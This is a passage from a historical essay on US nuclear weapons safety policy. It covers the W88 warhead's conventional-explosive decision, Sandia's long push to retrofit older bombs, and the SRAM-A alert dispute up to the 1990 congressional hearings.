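Mechanical devices also improved after a poor start, and by 1991, according to Kidder, they had worked successfully for more than 20 years. The 1968 rules nevertheless required every new design to be one-point safe without relying on such a device. Kidder wanted this requirement reconsidered because a mechanical device can also prevent a nuclear explosion if the high explosive goes off at several points, while one-point safety only covers detonation that starts at a single point.

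### What insensitive explosive cost

According to figures published by the House Armed Services Committee, conventional high explosive can detonate on impact at about 100 miles an hour, while insensitive high explosive requires about 1,200 to 1,300 miles an hour. The difference matters most in aircraft crashes and fires, in which conventional explosive is very likely to detonate. A detonation turns plutonium into particles small enough to inhale and could contaminate about 100 square kilometres downwind, whereas a fire without a detonation would contaminate about one. The panel cites clean-up estimates of more than half a billion dollars for the larger area.

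Insensitive explosive contains about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional high explosive. Getting the same energy therefore takes about one and a half times the weight of explosive and requires a larger warhead. A large bomb can accommodate the extra size and weight fairly easily, but an artillery shell has to fit a gun barrel, and a heavier warhead reduces a missile's range or the number of warheads it can carry.

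In 1978 the Senate Armed Services Committee strongly recommended insensitive high explosive for all future nuclear weapons. In 1983 the Defense Department and the Department of Energy agreed to use it in new weapons unless the system's design and operational requirements made conventional explosive necessary. This exception left the decision open whenever a service had a demanding requirement, as the Navy did for its new submarine missile, the Trident II.

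### The W88 decision

The Navy wanted the Trident II to carry eight W88 warheads over its full range. Conventional explosive made this possible. The House Armed Services Committee's panel gives three alternatives, any one of which would have made room for insensitive explosive:

- accept a modest reduction in the yield of each warhead;
- accept a loss of perhaps 10 per cent of the missile's range, which would have reduced either the targets it could reach or the area in which the submarine could operate;
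- carry seven warheads instead of eight.

The officials who chose conventional explosive in 1983 gave two reasons. They saw military value in keeping the missile's full range with a full load. They also judged that insensitive explosive would make almost no difference to the safety of a submarine missile, because the Navy handled its missiles in isolated places, far from the runways and fuel fires that threatened bombs. The distinction between submarine missiles and bombs was reasonable, since none of the 32 accidents on the official list had involved a Polaris, Poseidon or Trident missile.

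The panel does not name the person who made the decision. The Navy set the requirement, and the agreement between the two departments allowed such a requirement to prevail. Naval Gazing (2023), a hobbyist's website on naval history, says that both Los Alamos and Livermore offered designs and that the Navy chose Los Alamos mainly because it was willing to use the lighter conventional explosive. Los Alamos National Laboratory confirms that it designed the warhead, but I treat the Navy's motive as unconfirmed.

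If the website is right, competition between the laboratories worked against safety, because a laboratory that insisted on insensitive explosive risked losing the job.

The missile's layout made the choice of explosive more important. To fit a long-range missile inside a submarine, the designers placed the warheads in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor, which contained a propellant that could detonate. If a crew dropped a missile while loading it, the motor might explode and drive fragments into the sides of the warheads. The panel feared that several fragments could set off the high explosive at more than one point, which might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. A propellant that was very hard to detonate would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4 per cent, but the Navy did not use it in the third stage.

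### What later reviewers found

The panel recommended an urgent policy review of whether to continue production or redesign the missile, but it did not conclude that the 1983 decision had been wrong. Since about 1987, faster computers had allowed the laboratories to model an accidental detonation in three dimensions, and the results showed that some warheads were riskier than two-dimensional calculations had suggested. Officials did not have these results in 1983. But in 1990 the panel still lacked the data for a credible analysis of whether the Trident II met modern safety standards, so the 1983 officials had little basis for treating the benefit of insensitive explosive as insignificant.

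The Navy soon removed the most obvious danger without changing the warhead. Kidder reports that, on the panel's recommendation, crews began attaching the warheads only after the missile was in its launch tube. A motor explosion during loading could then no longer set them off. He also points out that the panel had largely overlooked the older Trident I, which had the same layout and was deployed in far larger numbers.

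Replacing the warhead would have been much harder. *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (Kidder, 1991) estimated that replacing the W88 with the W89, a warhead with all the modern safety features, would take three or four nuclear tests, and that a completely new design with insensitive explosive would need about five. The W89 had been meant for an Air Force missile that the government cancelled in September 1991, and Kidder expected its development to continue mainly as a possible replacement for older warheads such as the W88. *Nuclear weapons safety* (Harvey and Michalowski, 1994) found that safety changes to Trident would have only a minor effect on operations, especially if arms control reduced the number of warheads on each missile. But it estimated that the changes would cost several billion dollars and require a small number of nuclear tests, which the United States had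 stopped conducting in 1992.

The W88 still uses conventional explosive. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a programme to update the warhead began in 2012, and the government later expanded it to replace the ageing explosive with new conventional explosive. The War Zone's *First Improved W88 Nuclear Warhead for Navy's Trident Missiles* dates the first updated warhead to 1 July 2021. Physics Today's *Take your pick* reports that experts expect the Navy's planned W93 to use insensitive explosive.

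Not all specialists consider this problem urgent. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) reported that participants in a workshop on nuclear weapons were generally not very worried about the safety of existing warheads. No Trident accident has occurred, which is consistent with their view and with the 1983 judgement but does not show how small the risk was.

### Why the same authority did not protect the W88

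The W88 has ENDS, and Sandia's part of the warhead met Peurifoy's standard. The dispute was about the explosive in the nuclear part, which Los Alamos designed, and Peurifoy's signature gave him no control over that choice.

His position was also stronger than that of a manager at Los Alamos or Livermore. Sandia supplied the electrical system whichever laboratory won the competition, so a service could not avoid ENDS by choosing a different supplier. A Los Alamos director who refused to release a warhead with conventional explosive would have challenged a requirement that the Navy and the Department of Energy had already accepted. If he had refused before the competition was decided, the Navy could have turned to Livermore. Livermore might also have insisted on the safer, insensitive explosive, but neither laboratory could count on the other to do so. The panel valued competition because a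 second team could check difficult nuclear calculations. To prevent the laboratories from competing at the expense of safety, the government would have had to require insensitive explosive from both.

The programme's priorities also favoured ENDS. ENDS addressed nuclear detonation, which came first in the military characteristics and had a numerical limit. Insensitive explosive was regarded mainly as protection against plutonium scatter, which ranked below size and weight and had no numerical limit. Miller and colleagues published this ranking four years after the W88 decision, but the decision is consistent with it.

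Peurifoy's authority worked well for a feature that required little sacrifice from the services and that only Sandia could provide. With insensitive explosive, the Navy would have had to accept shorter range, lower yield or one fewer warhead on every missile. Somebody above both the Navy and the laboratories would have had to decide, before the design was fixed, that the extra safety was worth the loss. By the time the panel called for that decision, the first W88s were already entering the stockpile.

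## Safety concerns about weapons already deployed, 1974 to 1988

Peurifoy could refuse to release a new design, but he had no such power over weapons the services already held. In late 1973, soon after he became a director, he reviewed the stockpile using what Stan Spray's group had learned about fires and crashes. He concluded that the weapons carried by aircraft were a high risk and should take priority. Stevens recounts that Peurifoy proposed retrofitting four older bomb types with ENDS, and that his vice president, Glenn Fowler, agreed.

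On 1 February 1974 Ray Reynolds, a Sandia engineer, presented the proposal to the laboratory's top managers. Their reactions ranged from indifference to open opposition. Tom Cook, who ran Sandia's Livermore branch, and Al Narath, who ran research, argued that a retrofit would imply that Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect. They also said new weapons would eventually replace the old ones and the laboratory should spend its resources on research. Their view prevailed. Jack Howard, by then executive vice president, apparently stayed out of the argument.

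Sandia's reputation was a poor reason to leave a bomb on alert. The argument about replacement was more serious, and opponents of retrofits used it for the next fifteen years.

### The Fowler letter

Fowler and Peurifoy took the proposal to Washington anyway. In April 1974 they briefed Major General Ernest Graves, who directed the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work. Stevens says that Graves and his staff listened passively. But Graves accepted part of the argument. In September he wrote to Fowler and suggested that future weapons should have to stay safe even when a fault sent them false electrical signals. He did not suggest this for the weapons already in service.

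Fowler set out the safety concerns about weapons already deployed in a letter to Graves on 15 November 1974. Charles Burks, who managed the B61 bomb programme, drafted it. Stevens thinks only the Klee Committee's 1957 review had an influence on nuclear weapon safety comparable to the letter's.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985) includes a copy of the letter. Fowler explained that the designers of most of these weapons had expected them to spend long periods in storage bunkers and travel only briefly. In the early 1960s the services began keeping them loaded on aircraft instead. The written requirements did not account for this, and for some weapons they mentioned no kind of accident except fire.

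Fowler described three weaknesses in the existing safety devices. Nobody could be sure that they would stay safe in an accident, charred plastic or melted solder could let current bypass them, and stray voltages could operate them. He attached a summary of electrical faults involving aircraft and their bombs since 1961 to show that the danger from stray voltages was real.

His programme covered eleven groups of weapons over the next decade:

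| Weapon | Entered stockpile | Fowler's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| W25, Genie air-defence missile | 1957 | retire or retrofit |
| W28, Hound Dog missile | 1958 | retire or retrofit |
| B53 bomb | 1962 | retire or retrofit |
| B57 bomb, antisubmarine use | 1963 | retire or retrofit |
| B61 bomb, first three versions | from 1968 | retire or retrofit |
| W72, Walleye guided bomb | 1970 | retire or retrofit |
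| W69, short-range attack missile (SRAM) | 1972 | retire or retrofit |
| Mark 28 bomb, EX and RE versions | 1958 | replace with newer B61s and the B77 |
| Mark 28 bomb, FI version | 1962 | replace with the B77 |
| B43 bomb | 1960 | replace with newer B61s and the B77 |
| B57 bomb, tactical use | 1963 | replace with a new bomb |

The B77 was a large bomb still in development. In February, Peurifoy had wanted to retrofit the FI version of the Mark 28 and the B43. By November, Sandia was willing to wait for their replacements, so it had partly accepted its critics' argument. This made the plan cheaper, but it made the safety of some of the most important bombs depend on the completion of the B77.

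According to Stevens, Fowler also asked the Commission to warn the Secretary of Defense about the risk of keeping these weapons on quick reaction alert. Until the changes were made, he wanted alert duty limited to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". This advice does not appear in the 1985 copy, which seems to have gaps. Limiting alert duty would have reduced the danger faster than anything else in the programme, because a crew can unload a bomb without waiting for new parts. But the services would have had to give up the readiness they valued most.

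Fowler sent copies to the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore. The distribution list includes nobody at the Pentagon, but the letter reached Donald Cotter, who was now chairman of the Military Liaison Committee and the Secretary of Defense's assistant for atomic energy. Some Pentagon officials called it the "Halloween letter" because it had shocked him so much. Cotter had led the Mark 28 project at Sandia, and Fowler was saying that the bomb needed replacing. Schlosser quotes Cotter's response: "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe. Who do you guys think you are?"

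Peurifoy later wrote that the letter had destroyed "plausible deniability". Officials could still say that the matter needed more study, but they could no longer claim that nobody had told them about it.

### The burned board briefings

Sandia used a secluded part of one of its buildings to exhibit weapon parts that had been burned or crushed in tests and accidents. Spray explained to visitors what had happened to each part, and people began to call his talk the "burned board" briefing. Cotter and Graves saw it, and Stevens heard that they reacted so angrily that their comments "defied reason". The National Security Archive suggests that they took the briefing as a challenge to their management of the stockpile.

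Cotter's executive secretary, Colonel Richard Brodie, soon took steps to require insensitive high explosive in the B77. Brodie later retired from the Air Force and joined Peurifoy's staff.

Stevens estimated that Sandia gave about 245 briefings to 2,200 people between January 1975 and mid-1985. About 800 of them came from outside the laboratory, including several secretaries of the armed services, senior generals and admirals, chairmen of the Military Liaison Committee and panels of the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board. By 1990 the total audience had reached about 5,000.

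These numbers show how persistent Sandia was, but also how little a good demonstration could achieve by itself. Nearly two-thirds of the audience up to 1985 worked for Sandia. An engineer who saw the charred boards could change a design drawing, but a general who agreed completely would still need money, factory time and another agency's consent before anyone changed a bomb.

### From joint study to retrofit plan

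Stevens describes most of the replies to Fowler as delaying actions disguised as requests for detailed safety studies. The main official response came on 6 May 1975, when the Military Liaison Committee approved a plan for the Defense Department and the Energy Research and Development Administration, the Commission's successor, to study the whole stockpile jointly. Each service and the civilian agency formed its own technical working group. Spray and his colleague Jay Grear devised a common method, so every group used the same definition of modern safety standards and ranked possible accidents by severity and likelihood.

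Stevens thought the work was excellent, partly because the services chose people for their technical competence. His praise weakens the suspicion that the study was merely a way to stall. A Pentagon official had good reason to want others to check Sandia's findings before changing hundreds of bombs. The groups confirmed Sandia's basic finding that older weapons would behave unpredictably in severe accidents. But the charter then required the services' safety study groups to consider the results, which caused further delay.

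The Joint Chiefs of Staff ran a separate study from 1975 to 1977. Its scope formally included safety, but its members left nuclear detonation safety to the joint study and concentrated on preventing unauthorised use. The Joint Chiefs never gave Sandia the results, although a Sandia employee had worked on the study full-time.

An unsigned paper from April 1975, also reproduced by Sandia National Laboratories, made a military argument for safer weapons. Its author noted that the accidents at Palomares and Thule had ended airborne alert, and asked what would happen to the rest of the alert force after an accident with a nuclear yield. If politicians grounded the bombers, the services would lose far more readiness than they would through a retrofit. The author also warned that weapons begun in 1975 would not enter the stockpile before 1980, so the existing ones needed attention in the meantime.

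In November 1977 Brodie turned the joint study's findings into a schedule that fitted the retrofits to the amount of work the factories could do each year. The FI version of the Mark 28 would get an interim electrical safety modification in fiscal years 1979 and 1980, and the B77 would replace it between 1982 and 1985. The Titan II missile's warhead would get new electrical safety parts on the same schedule as the Mark 28. For the Genie, Brodie proposed changing the safety rules so that crews would not load it in peacetime. This change required no new hardware.

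The following month, the government cancelled the B77, the planned replacement for the old bombs, because it had become too expensive. Livermore blamed Sandia's safety system for the cost, although later reviews attributed it to the number of new technologies in the bomb.

The Department of Energy sent a version of Brodie's plan to the Pentagon in September 1978. The Pentagon endorsed its goal in March 1979 but preferred replacing weapons to retrofitting them. It accepted two of the proposed retrofits, asked for more studies of ten weapon systems and recommended leaving out another 17. It also insisted that retrofits must not interfere with the production of new weapons. Both kinds of work used the same factories and the same civilian budget, so under this condition retrofits had to wait whenever factory capacity or money was short.

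In April 1980 Sandia's president, Morgan Sparks, told the House Armed Services Committee that the budget did not include the money requested for the programme, and he hoped the fiscal 1982 budget would. The Mark 28 had been Strategic Air Command's most widely deployed bomb when Fowler wrote his letter. According to Schlosser, work on it began in 1984, stopped a year later because the money had run out, and resumed in 1988. Stevens counts only three hardware retrofits in the whole programme, although some other weapons became less of a concern because the services retired them early or changed how they deployed them.

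Peurifoy also tried less direct approaches. Schlosser reports that Strategic Air Command eventually agreed to put coded locks on its bombs to prevent unauthorised use, which required new control boxes in its aircraft. Sandia was to make the boxes, and Peurifoy quietly had them built with a generator for the special ENDS arming signal. Unlike the F-4, these bombers could then arm a bomb fitted with the new safety parts, but the older bombs still needed those parts.

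### The case against retrofits

The services had serious arguments against retrofitting old weapons. No accident had caused a nuclear explosion, and major accidents had become very rare after airborne alert ended. A retrofit added no military capability to an old bomb, while the same money could help pay for a new one that was both safer and more useful. Schlosser gives an official estimate of $360 million for retrofitting the two most widely used Air Force bombs. The Defense Nuclear Agency warned that spending on retrofits would probably reduce the funds for future weapons.

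The Navy's trouble with the W47 had shown that a new safety device could disable a warhead. A retrofit also took weapons off alert and required additional handling and disassembly. Air Force officers later argued that better procedures and fire control had already made a fire less likely, and that the last of the old weapons would soon leave service.

The Air Force's Inspector General, Major General Howard Leaf, asked a consultant, Harold Smith, to examine Sandia's claim that older weapons were unpredictable in severe accidents. Smith concluded that their behaviour was highly predictable, because damaged wires would short to ground and keep power away from the critical parts. A fire might therefore turn the bomb into a dud, but he considered this a problem of reliability, not safety.

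Smith may well have been right about most fires. Short circuits often disable equipment, and his explanation was consistent with the accident record. But his conclusion also had to hold in the rare case where current took another path. Sandia's own designers had once made the same assumption, until Spray's tests proved them wrong. The joint working groups, which included members from the services, had examined the question and sided with Sandia. Stevens is too dismissive in calling Smith's opinion "incredibly naïve", since the theory was plausible, but the evidence against it was strong.

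An Air Force study, apparently the same one, also gave Sandia some support. Schlosser writes that it urged the Air Force to speed up the Mark 28 retrofit and take extraordinary steps against fires in the meantime. Someone confident that the bomb was safe could still have recommended both measures as precautions, but the advice weakened the case for waiting.

The argument for replacing old weapons instead of retrofitting them depended on the new weapons arriving on time. A retrofit is probably a waste if a new bomb is two years away, but if the wait is fifteen years, it protects people for most of the old bomb's remaining life. But officials made the choice one budget at a time, and a replacement always seemed close enough to justify delaying the retrofit again. Nobody had set a date after which an unmodified weapon had to come off alert. By 1985, the end of Fowler's proposed decade, the Mark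 28 retrofit had barely begun.

It is harder to judge whether the retrofits were worth their cost, because nobody had a reliable estimate of the chance of an accidental explosion. But $360 million was modest compared with other spending on the bomber force. Schlosser reports that in 1979 the Air Force planned to spend at least $10 billion to equip its B-52s with cruise missiles. The retrofits competed for money in the civilian weapons budget, so officials compared them with new warheads rather than with the whole cost of keeping bombers on alert.

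### Grand Forks and Damascus

Two accidents in the same week of September 1980 tested these arguments. On 15 September a B-52 caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, with twelve nuclear weapons on board, including SRAMs, whose warheads were on Fowler's list. The wind blew the flames away from the weapons. Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, had been sent a copy of Fowler's letter in 1974. In 1988 he told a closed Senate hearing that if the wind had blown the other way, the result could have been worse than Chernobyl.

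Three days later, fuel leaked from a Titan II missile in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas. The missile exploded early on 19 September and threw its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. One serviceman died and 21 people were injured. Brodie's schedule had called for new electrical safety parts in all the Titan II warheads by the end of fiscal 1980, less than two weeks away.

Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, so the services' record remained intact. But Grand Forks provided no evidence that the weapons could survive a fire, because the flames never reached them. The Grand Forks fire also showed that bombers were still dangerous after airborne alert ended, because they could burn on the ground fully loaded. The official list of 32 accidents includes Damascus but not Grand Forks, so anyone relying on it would miss one of the best reasons to worry about the SRAM.

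The Damascus warhead is better evidence for the services, since it went through a violent explosion without detonating, but it was only one warhead.

Even with ENDS, the weapons at Grand Forks could have scattered plutonium if the flames had reached them and set off their conventional high explosive.

The accidents brought Sandia more attention. Burks briefed the Military Liaison Committee in October. In December, Peurifoy briefed Edward Giller, a retired Air Force general, who passed Sandia's concerns on to Lew Allen, the Air Force Chief of Staff. Allen was unusually well placed to understand the problem because he had worked at Los Alamos. Leaf had first heard Sandia's case in June, and Peurifoy briefed him again in January 1981.

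Stevens credits Leaf with improvements in fire-fighting at bomber bases and changes in how crews started B-52 engines while on alert. Schlosser says that the Air Force did not follow the study's advice on fire precautions. Both accounts can be true if the changes were real but fell short of the extraordinary steps the study recommended. The Air Force could also improve fire-fighting without involving another agency or needing a new part.

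After the Damascus accident, the Department of Energy responded by asking the laboratories for material that officials could use to reassure the public. Sandia produced more than 500 pages, including answers to 117 possible questions, but hardly anyone used the material.

### Dual-agency responsibility

Kennedy's 1961 memorandum had given the civilian agency a continuing role in safety decisions about weapons in military custody. By 1970 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, had rescinded it in a general clear-out of old directives, despite an appeal from the Commission. The two agencies continued to work together out of habit.

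In 1975, as Congress had required, officials began to study whether the Defense Department should take over the civilian weapons programme. Peurifoy and Cotter disagreed about much else, but both recognised that safety and control of use would decide the matter. Stevens and Marvin Gustavson of Livermore wrote a paper that introduced the term "dual-agency judgment and responsibilities" for the principle that each agency judged the safety of the same weapons for itself. The final report, accepted in January 1976, used this principle as a leading argument for keeping the programme civilian.

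The practice soon weakened. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had overseen it, no longer existed, and the weapons programme ranked lower in the new Department of Energy than it had in the Commission. By Stevens's count, ten important supporters, whom he called "lions", had retired or moved on. To save money, Cotter cut the safety staff in his office from three officers to one in 1977. Stevens found no sign of a conspiracy.

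Attempts to write the principle down ran into a dispute over jurisdiction. Joe Luger, a retired colonel who handled nuclear safety for the Army staff, openly denied that the civilians had any legitimate role in the safety of weapons in military custody. In May 1978 the Pentagon sent a draft agreement that would have made the Department of Energy subordinate on nuclear safety, and Stevens traced the wording to Luger. Sandia's president protested twice. Major General Joseph Bratton, the Department of Energy's weapons director, helped to rewrite the text, but the Pentagon was still circulating its own draft at the end of 1979.

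Alfred Starbird, who had set the terms for civilian voting in the late 1950s, then led another review of whether to transfer the programme. Safety was not on his agenda until Peurifoy had Stevens brief the review group. The group found that no governing directive was in force and that nobody managed safety, security and control of use as a whole. Ted Gold, a Sandia employee who had helped write the group's report, moved to the Pentagon and drafted an agreement that both departments accepted on 17 January 1983. The agreement described their relationship as one of "checks-and-balances" and made them jointly responsible for identifying and resolving safety problems.

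The agreement settled whether the civilians had a say, but not who had to act. Stevens believed responsibility should be joint, so that each department had to judge whether the total risk was acceptable. If it was merely shared, each could look after its own part and assume the other was handling the rest. George Dacey, by then Sandia's president, told him he saw no real difference between "joint" and "shared".

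Another dispute shows a benefit of requiring both agencies' consent. In 1977 the Military Liaison Committee approved an increase of roughly 300 per cent in the amount of plutonium that weapons stored together could contain. The change had to go into a technical manual, which required the Department of Energy's agreement. The department refused because the weapons laboratories wanted experts to examine the danger at each site. The two sides argued over the wording for about a year without agreeing, and in 1981 they began a joint study.

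Because the manual needed the civilians' consent, they could block a change they considered dangerous. A retrofit required the Department of Energy to pay for the parts, the factories to find time, and the service to release its weapons and accept them back. Any of these organisations could delay the work, and none had to start it by a set date. The need for agreement had protected a plutonium limit, but it also made old bombs harder to change.

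In February 1984, a revised Defense Department directive gave Cotter's former office overall responsibility for the safety programme for nuclear weapon systems, a responsibility no official had formally held before. It also required safety study reports within four months, with a statement of what the service intended to do about each recommendation. The Army had been holding back such reports for several years. But the directive did not require a service to accept a recommendation or a retrofit.

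In 1985 a presidential task group used the retrofit programme as a test of how well the Defense Department and the Department of Energy worked together. Its members were dismayed that the programme had already taken more than five years, and they called for stronger high-level oversight. In early 1987 Congress replaced the Military Liaison Committee with a Nuclear Weapons Council and gave it the job of considering safety. The council had two members from the Defense Department and one from the Department of Energy. The Department of Energy's seat was meant for its weapons chief, but for most of the council's first three and a half years a stand-in without Senate confirmation filled that post.

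## How concerns reached Congress, cabinet secretaries and the President

By 1987 Sandia had been trying for more than twelve years to get old weapons retrofitted or taken off alert. Civilians had overruled the armed services much faster in the early 1960s. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited NATO countries in December 1960 and worried about who really controlled the American nuclear weapons there. Eighteen months later President Kennedy ordered coded locks for those weapons, although the services did not want them.

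### Coded locks for weapons in Europe

The programme called the locks permissive action links, or PALs. A PAL is a switch in the weapon's arming circuit that closes only after somebody enters a code. It protects against unauthorised use, whereas a safety switch protects against accidents and mistakes. The National Security Archive explains that deliberate misuse was getting more attention because allied forces were about to learn how to use the American weapons in their countries.

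The lock came from safety work. Sandia's sensing switches closed when they detected the motion of flight, so they did not suit demolition charges, which are never flown. Donald Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented a switch that could respond to a series of electrical pulses instead. Stevens, who was not involved, recounts that Leon Smith and Donald Cotter described this work in a routine briefing to Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at Los Alamos. Agnew then travelled to Europe as the Joint Committee's scientific adviser. On his return he realised that Wilkes's switch could address the committee's concern about custody.

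Defense Department officials and senior officers chaired three secret studies of the idea in 1961 and early 1962. Some rejected any new hardware on the grounds that guards and procedures were enough. Schlosser quotes the Joint Chiefs of Staff arguing that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness". Jack Howard, who showed officers a prototype, recalled that they found it an interesting solution to a problem they did not have. The services also objected to the original name, "prescribed action link", and insisted on "permissive".

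The laboratories supported coded controls in a joint report in October 1961, but they disagreed about how strongly to advocate them. Marvin Gustavson of Livermore had written a section promoting an extreme version of the lock, and Stevens had the job of getting it removed. Gustavson told him that Livermore would withdraw its endorsement of the whole report if he kept trying, and Sandia gave in.

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160. It required rapid installation of PALs in all American nuclear weapon systems deployed in support of NATO and directed the laboratories to develop more advanced versions. The Atomic Energy Commission received an extra $23 million for the work, so money for the locks did not have to come from funds for new warheads.

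The Joint Chiefs' concern about readiness was partly justified, because the batteries and chargers for the first locks proved unreliable. Some officers complained that civilians had forced equipment on them that endangered their missions. Two Sandia engineers went to Europe, where they worked with the troops to fix the faults and sent back information for design changes. Stevens says this eased the worst of the resentment, though some of it lasted for decades. The order covered only weapons for NATO, and according to Schlosser, Strategic Air Command resisted locks in its bombs for almost twenty years.

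### The loss of the Atomic Energy Commission

Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer who worked on weapons policy in the White House in the early 1970s, thought that safety lost a strong advocate when the government abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. He recalled that the Commission stood up to the military and worked closely with Congress and the White House, citing the coded locks as an example. In his view, much of that initiative and independence disappeared when the Energy Research and Development Administration took over. He thought the Department of Energy was still strong under its first secretary, James Schlesinger, but weakened later.

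Moe gives the Commission some of the credit that belongs to the Joint Committee. For instance, he said that the Commission could pass laws, which only Congress could do. The Commission also still existed in 1974, when its weapons director listened passively to Glenn Fowler's proposal for retrofits and then received his letter, so the Commission's abolition cannot explain the first refusal to act. It better explains the years that followed, because Congress also abolished the Joint Committee, and Sandia no longer had a specialised committee to appeal to.

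Moe thought Fowler and Robert Peurifoy should have approached the Joint Committee or its staff while they could. He did not remember anyone from Sandia raising the matter with him at the White House. The route through the Joint Committee, which had produced the coded locks, was probably still open in 1974, but Sandia's engineers did not use it.

### The SRAM-A and the unanswered letters

The SRAM-A was a short-range missile that bombers carried to attack ground targets. Its W69 warhead was on Fowler's list in 1974. Schlosser writes that Strategic Air Command was still loading about a thousand of these missiles onto alert bombers in the late 1980s.

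On 26 February 1988 Peurifoy, by then a vice president of Sandia, asked Troy Wade to arrange for the Nuclear Weapons Council to visit the laboratory and hear about the older weapons. Wade, who was the acting head of the Department of Energy's weapons programme and held the department's seat on the council, did not reply.

Less than three weeks later Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the problem with Joseph Salgado, the department's under secretary. Salgado agreed that it was serious and said that the Secretaries of Energy and Defense should both have heard about it. But he named Wade to deal with it instead of telling the Secretary of Energy himself.

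Wade then exchanged letters with Robert Barker, the Secretary of Defense's assistant for atomic energy and a former colleague from Livermore's nuclear testing programme. Stevens calls their correspondence "evasive actions". He also says that Barker, as executive secretary of the council's standing committee, largely controlled what the senior safety bodies discussed. Stevens admits that others could interpret these events differently and that he may not know the whole story. Wade and Barker may simply have believed that the planned replacement, the SRAM II, was the sensible solution.

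### Moe's review

In mid-1988 the Department of Energy began a review of how it managed weapon safety, partly because of pressure from Theodore Dobry, an official in its safety division who complained that existing procedures were inadequate. He wanted the weapons programme to use the nuclear power industry's probabilistic methods, but Stevens opposed this. The report on the Challenger space shuttle accident helped Dobry's case for a review. The department hired the contractor Pacific-Sierra Research, and Moe, a senior officer at the company, led the work.

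Peurifoy became the review's technical adviser, and Stevens, by then a consultant, drafted a paper of discussion topics. Because both men were closely involved, Moe's findings were not a fully independent check on Sandia's claims.

Moe used the SRAM-A as his main example of weak management. He concluded in July 1988 that attention to safety had waned and that the potential for an accident would stay "unacceptably high" until the issues were resolved. He recommended creating a safety committee under the Nuclear Weapons Council and having the Department of Energy chair the council whenever it considered safety. Under his plan, serious disputes would go to the council, and both secretaries would be kept informed.

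Moe could recommend changes but not order them, and his client was an office under Wade. He briefed officials in both departments and later recalled that "nothing much happened".

Sandia's staff next drafted a letter about the missile to the under secretary of energy. In one of his last acts before leaving in spring 1989, Sandia's president, Welber, softened the wording and addressed the letter to Wade instead, to keep good relations with the official Sandia normally reported to. Wade had already had a year to act, and he did not answer this letter either.

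Peurifoy was also making sure that nobody could blame Sandia for keeping quiet. On 1 March 1989 he had members of its legal staff examine whether the laboratory had adequately reported its safety concerns to the government over the years. As Stevens reads the documents, they found that Sandia had met its formal obligations and had sometimes gone outside normal channels. But the laboratory could meet those obligations by writing to an official who never replied, and bombers were still on alert with the missile.

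### Senator Glenn and Secretary Watkins

On 26 April 1989 Senator John Glenn of Ohio visited Sandia with Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico. Peurifoy had half an hour with Glenn and showed him a picture of the Grand Forks bomber fire, a display of the many briefings Sandia had given to officials, and Moe's study. Glenn asked what James Watkins, the new Secretary of Energy, thought about the problem. Peurifoy said that Watkins did not know about it. Glenn was about to travel with Watkins to the department's Savannah River plant and said he would raise the problem with him.

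Wade could no longer keep the matter from his secretary, and the department rehired Moe to brief Watkins and Dick Cheney, the new Secretary of Defense. Watkins's staff told Moe that he could not say some of what he had planned, but he refused to change it. Moe also insisted that Peurifoy attend. Peurifoy was on holiday in Texas, and his superior at Sandia would not approve a travel advance. Albert Narath, the laboratory's new president, wanted him at a management meeting that day but gave way after some discussion. Sandia's managers had nearly kept Peurifoy away from a cabinet secretary who finally wanted to hear the laboratory's concerns, after it had spent fourteen years briefing thousands of people about them.

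Moe recalled that Watkins, a retired admiral, thought an accident would be terrible and would embarrass the President. Watkins promised to speak to Cheney the next day. He could argue for taking the missile off alert, but only Cheney or the President could order the Air Force to do it. According to Moe, the only immediate result was another study.

### The annual report to the President

The two departments sent the President an annual report on the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. Sandia contributed a draft, the Department of Energy revised it, and the two departments then had to agree on the text. For years, Stevens used this process to make Sandia's managers think about safety at least once a year. He later considered the effort a failure, except that it had interested a few of them.

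In 1989 Sandia's staff tried to include the SRAM-A in the report for 1988, but junior officers who worked for Barker and Wade resisted. R. Jeffrey Smith of the Washington Post later wrote that Defense Department objections delayed the report by more than three months.

The finished report, the U.S. Department of Defense and U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapons Surety* (September 1989), says that the SRAM-A was the only nuclear weapon on bomber alert without improved protection against accidental detonation, which concerned both departments. The proposed solution was to replace the missile with the SRAM II between 1993 and 1998. But the report's summary tells the President that the departments had no significant disagreement over their responsibilities for safety.

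A President who read this would have learned about the problem without seeing that he had a decision to make. The published text does not present removing the SRAM-A from alert as an option. According to the same report, the Air Force had recently withdrawn its unmodified Mark 28 bombs from alert and kept only those with new electrical safety parts. It may have treated the two weapons differently because modified Mark 28s could replace the unmodified ones, whereas it had no modified SRAM-A.

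Watkins told Smith that he had used the dispute to get the Pentagon's approval for a new safety committee. He also said that Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, had explained the problem to President Bush with Cheney's agreement. Watkins said he would otherwise have gone to Bush on his own. If this account is right, the concern had reached the President before it became public, and the missiles had stayed on alert.

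### A study that required numbers

The Nuclear Weapon Council Weapon Safety Committee started work in autumn 1989, more than a year after Moe had proposed it, with Barker as one of its two chairmen. By then, the Department of Energy's member of the SRAM-A safety study group had written a minority opinion that the missile did not meet the safety standards. The committee ordered a special study. Barker wrote the study's instructions, which required estimates of specific probabilities, although Sandia had long argued that nobody could calculate these for old electrical parts in a fire.

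Asking for numbers was reasonable, since an official who has to weigh readiness against safety needs some idea of the size of the risk. But the instructions left the missiles on alert while the analysts worked. The civilians could not force a decision in the council's standing committee either. Stevens says the Defense Department could outvote the Department of Energy there five to one, and that the civilians had no veto.

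### The hearings of May 1990

In May 1990 the directors of all three weapons laboratories told Congress that they wanted the SRAM-A taken off alert bombers. Narath said he would like to see the exposure "reduced at this time", according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). Livermore's director, John Nuckolls, told reporters that the odds of an accident were much less than one in 100. The newspaper gives no unit for his figure, so it is as ambiguous as the old one-in-a-million limit.

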